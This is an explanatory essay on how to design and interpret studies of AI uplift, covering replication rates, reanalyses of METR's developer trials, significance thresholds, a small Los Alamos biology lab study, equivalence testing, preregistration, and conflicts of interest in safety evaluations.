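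Results were confirmed less often when researchers collected new data or found data that the original study hadn't used. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 274 claims from 164 papers. The new studies found a significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims (55%). When each paper was weighted equally, the rate was 49%, close to the 47% from six earlier projects that *What is replication?* cites. Most of the new studies were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time, so small samples explain few of the failures.

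The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones. In a trial with two equal arms, these correspond to differences of about 0.52 and 0.20 standard deviations. Researchers who believed the original figure would recruit about 118 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, but they would need nearly 780 if the new figure were true.

Some of this shrinkage comes from how researchers choose what to publish and replicate. The project replicated only positive results, and positive results from small studies tend to be too large. Suppose an assistant's true uplift is 0.2 standard deviations and a study has 55 people in each arm. The measured difference is significant at the 5% level only if it is at least 0.37, so any significant benefit the study reports will be at least 85% larger than the true one.

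The replication and reanalysis projects covered only papers from 2009 to 2018, before modern chatbots, and there seem to be no comparable figures for uplift studies. So the projects' rates are only a starting point for judging a new uplift result. But uplift studies share some of the likely causes of failure, including small samples and many possible ways to analyze the data.

#### What counts as a replication?

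The 49% also depends on what counts as success. The replication project compared 13 measures, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%. The highest came from pooling the old and new data, so the original result counted toward its own replication. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell inside the new study's confidence interval.

METR's second developer trial failed to replicate its first, if replication means that the original estimate falls within the new confidence intervals. The first trial found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the intervals for both groups in the second only extended to 9% longer. However, the tools, the pay and most of the developers had changed, so the first result could still have been right for early 2025.

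Other fields have milder versions of this problem. The replication project gives the example of a 2009 experiment that used President Obama to study political behaviour. Someone repeating it now could use Obama again or the current president, depending on what they think mattered about him. Likewise, if another firm gives its staff a newer version of the assistant and measures an uplift of 9 instead of the original 6, the difference may be due to a better assistant, different staff or an error in the original result. Adding a third arm with the old version, if it is still available, would help to separate these explanations.

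### An outside reanalysis of METR's second trial

METR released the data from both of its developer trials, so outsiders can test how robust its results are. TFD, a blogger, reanalyzed the second trial, in which many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

TFD combined the returning and new developers, used what appeared to be METR's method, and estimated a 6% speed-up. This fits METR's separate estimates of 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, which average about 6% when weighted by the number of developers.

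TFD then divided the tasks by how much time developers had expected AI to save:

| Expected saving from AI | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| More than an hour, approximately | 12% |
| Less than that | 5% |
| All tasks | 6% |

Developers made these forecasts before the coin flip, so the comparison within each group is still fair. The result suggests that gains on some tasks were larger than the 6% average. It also supports METR's view that AI helps more on the tasks developers withheld.

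However, the evidence for a difference between the two groups is weak. TFD first tried the raw difference between the forecasts, got odd results, and switched to a one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, with the stated aim of finding larger speed-ups. TFD also gives no margins of error. METR's intervals suggest that the gap between two groups of tasks would have a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points or more, so a 7-point gap could easily be due to chance.

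No reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted or repair the times they recorded inconsistently while agents ran in the background. TFD tried a rough adjustment for the missing work by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It gave the missing tasks an extra 7 points of speed-up. It gave the missing developers a speed-up of 25%, the highest estimated for anyone in the trial, before any extra for their tasks. This raised the overall speed-up to about 20%. TFD warns that the adjustment isn't a true correction, and different guesses about the missing work would give very different answers.

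### Statistical certainty or rich description?

Researchers also disagree about how much statistical certainty an uplift study needs. Kelly and colleagues want new claims about AI's effects to have a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI had no effect. They also want researchers to work out in advance how many participants they need to meet the stricter threshold.

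Suppose researchers test 100 AI tools, of which 20 really change performance, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. On average, they will detect 16 real effects. With a threshold of 0.05, they will also get an average of 4 false alarms from the other 80 tools, so about 20% of their positive results will be wrong. With a threshold of 0.005, they will average 0.4 false alarms, and about 2% of their positive results will be wrong.

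The stricter threshold works this well only if studies are larger. A study with 110 people, the median in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, has about a 55% chance of detecting an uplift of 0.4 standard deviations at the usual threshold and 24% at the stricter one. The stricter threshold also makes exaggeration worse in small studies. In the earlier example with a true uplift of 0.2, the measured uplift would have to reach 0.54 to pass. Kelly and colleagues accept a looser threshold for direct replications and for registered studies with more than 1,000 people per arm.

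Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, a common but complex biology task that took about three days. None had laboratory experience. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT's o1 model, and five could use only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one without it.

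A difference at least this large would occur by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). No result from this study could have met the 0.005 threshold. Even if all five people with ChatGPT had succeeded and all five without it had failed, the p-value would have been 0.008.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal tests don't make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They recommend splitting the work into segments, recording the mistakes people make in each, and giving observations of how people use the AI as much weight as the scores.

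The researchers also observed problems that a p-value would not have shown. While planning the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice. It often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none, and some people found the voice annoying. The o1 model seemed to fix the button problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. The researchers concluded that instructions for specific equipment are a weak point in AI help, and that developers might add safeguards there.

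Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them. If two unusually careful people happened to be in the ChatGPT group, the researchers could describe their success in great detail and still wrongly credit the AI. The success rates also don't show what either group could do alone, because experts helped participants who got stuck.

Detailed reporting makes errors easier to find. According to the text, one person in the internet group had succeeded and one more did so on a second attempt, but the total given is three. The researchers also published every participant's results, which show that three people did complete the steps. A laboratory test confirmed the intended product for only two of those three, compared with three of the four people who completed the steps with ChatGPT.

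Kelly and colleagues and Romero-Severson and colleagues both want researchers to collect chat logs, recordings and interviews, and both think a larger study is better if everything else is equal. They disagree about whether a small study needs a formal test.

### What does a safety decision need?

Paskov and colleagues note that New York and California have passed laws requiring AI developers to report safety evaluations publicly, and that developers have promised to act when their models reach risk thresholds. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that regulators don't currently need a single go/no-go answer from uplift studies. But once a developer has set a threshold, someone has to decide whether the model has reached it.

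Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model raises novices' success rate on a dangerous task by 10 percentage points or more. The table shows four possible results:

| Study | Uplift in points (95% interval) | p-value | Is uplift below 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 (−10 to +14) | 0.74 | Unclear |
| B | +2 (−2 to +6) | 0.33 | Probably |
| C | +5 (+2 to +8) | 0.001 | Probably |
| D | +14 (+1 to +27) | 0.03 | Unclear, and the best estimate is above 10 |

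Only study C meets the 0.005 threshold, although its uplift is probably too small to require safeguards. Study D is the most worrying, but it misses the threshold. Studies A and B both find no significant uplift, but only B gives the developer reason to think a 10-point uplift is unlikely. Treating A as evidence of safety would be a serious mistake. Real trials can produce results like A's. For example, the Active Site trial found no significant benefit on its main outcome, but its data were compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate.

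Researchers can rule out a dangerous uplift only if the upper end of their confidence interval is below the level they consider dangerous. If 20% of people succeed with or without AI, a study needs about 500 people for an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of 10 percentage points, and about 2,000 to rule out 5 points. Kelly and colleagues suggest considering this approach, called equivalence testing, but their 0.005 threshold is for testing whether there is any effect at all.

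The right standard also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If leaving out necessary safeguards is 50 times as harmful as adding unnecessary ones, the developer should add them whenever the probability of dangerous uplift is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Descriptive results from a small study like the one at Los Alamos can't bring the probability low enough to justify leaving safeguards out, but they can give a reason for concern and suggest which safeguards to try.

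Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the treatment arm have at least as many people as one divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up each time, the arm should have at least 100 people, so that researchers can see successes that happen about 1% of the time. These rare successes matter because persistent attackers try again. Someone with a 1% chance of success per attempt and a 1% chance of giving up after each failure has about a 50% chance of eventually succeeding.

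A study of 100 people is too small to reliably detect rare successes. If each person has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that nobody succeeds. Researchers would need about 300 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and many more to tell whether AI caused it.

### Writing the plan down first

Researchers can make any result look stronger by choosing the analysis after they see the data. In an example from Kelly and colleagues, a study measures 12 outcomes in 4 subgroups. If the 48 tests are independent and AI has no effect, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold is 91%. With a 0.5% threshold, the chance is still 21%, so a stricter threshold doesn't eliminate the problem.

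Preregistration means publishing a dated study plan before collecting data. The plan should state the main outcome, the number of participants, the analysis and the reasons for excluding anyone. Researchers can still change the plan if they report and explain the change. If TFD had chosen the one-hour cut-off before seeing METR's data, the gap between 12% and 5% would be more convincing, though still uncertain.

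For a safety study, the plan should also state the decision rule, because a developer that chooses the 10-point limit after seeing an uplift of 9 has not really tested the model against it. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. They also want developers to report how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether anyone involved disagreed with the interpretation.

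Their proposed standard mainly covers benchmarks, but these questions suit uplift studies equally well.

### Confidential results and conflicts of interest

Some results can't be published in full, because a detailed report on how AI helps novices with dangerous biology could itself help an attacker, and because companies want to protect commercial information. Paskov and colleagues note that published uplift studies, including one by Anthropic, often leave out important methods.

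McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including its statement in the public report. This arrangement doesn't fit well into the four levels of openness, in which verification comes after sharing. An institute that has seen every transcript may have checked a secret study more thoroughly than anyone has checked a public one. Outsiders still have to trust the institute, so it should state what it examined and which checks it ran, not just that it was satisfied.

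Secrecy can also make AI look safer than it is, if developers tend to withhold the studies that find dangerous uplift. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many studies were run. A developer could publicly register each study when it starts, along with a hash of the confidential plan. An institute could later use the hash to confirm that the plan it received was the original, and everyone else could see from the register that a result was missing.

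The company that sells the firm's assistant would like the study to find a large uplift. If the same company tests whether its model helps attackers, it would prefer a small one. Either preference could influence the choice of tasks, participants or outcomes, although it doesn't prove that the result is wrong. A replay would reproduce the result even if the study had been influenced in this way. McCaslin and colleagues point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

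Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to report funding, free access to models, and who had the final say over the design, analysis and publication. Romero-Severson and colleagues disclose that OpenAI gave them access to ChatGPT and thank two of its employees for technical help. Disclosure makes readers aware of a possible bias but doesn't remove it. The firm would be better protected if it had someone with no stake in the assistant choose the spreadsheets and agreed in advance to publish whatever the study finds.

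### How quickly does a finding age?

An uplift result can be out of date before anyone has time to replicate it. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in METR's first trial writes that models improved greatly within months and could do far more with less guidance than those available in February 2025. The developer could believe that AI had slowed them down during the trial, but found it much harder to believe by the time of writing.

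If a study shows that a model helps novices do something dangerous, the danger remains for as long as people can use that model, whatever is released later. But a finding that a model gives little help may not hold for the next model. Suppose study B's upper limit of 6 points is correct and each new model adds up to 2 points. The limit is then 8 points for the next model and 10 for the one after that, so the developer can no longer rule out a 10-point uplift. Better training for users or a more convenient app could raise the limit to 10 points even sooner.

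Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that designing, running and interpreting a laboratory study could take weeks to months, which is too long to repeat for every release. They suggest running a few large studies to find out exactly where AI helps people, then building cheap tests of those areas that developers can run on each new model. A large jump in scores could prompt a new human study. The tests would still need occasional checks against real people, because a model can get better at answering questions without people getting better at using its answers.
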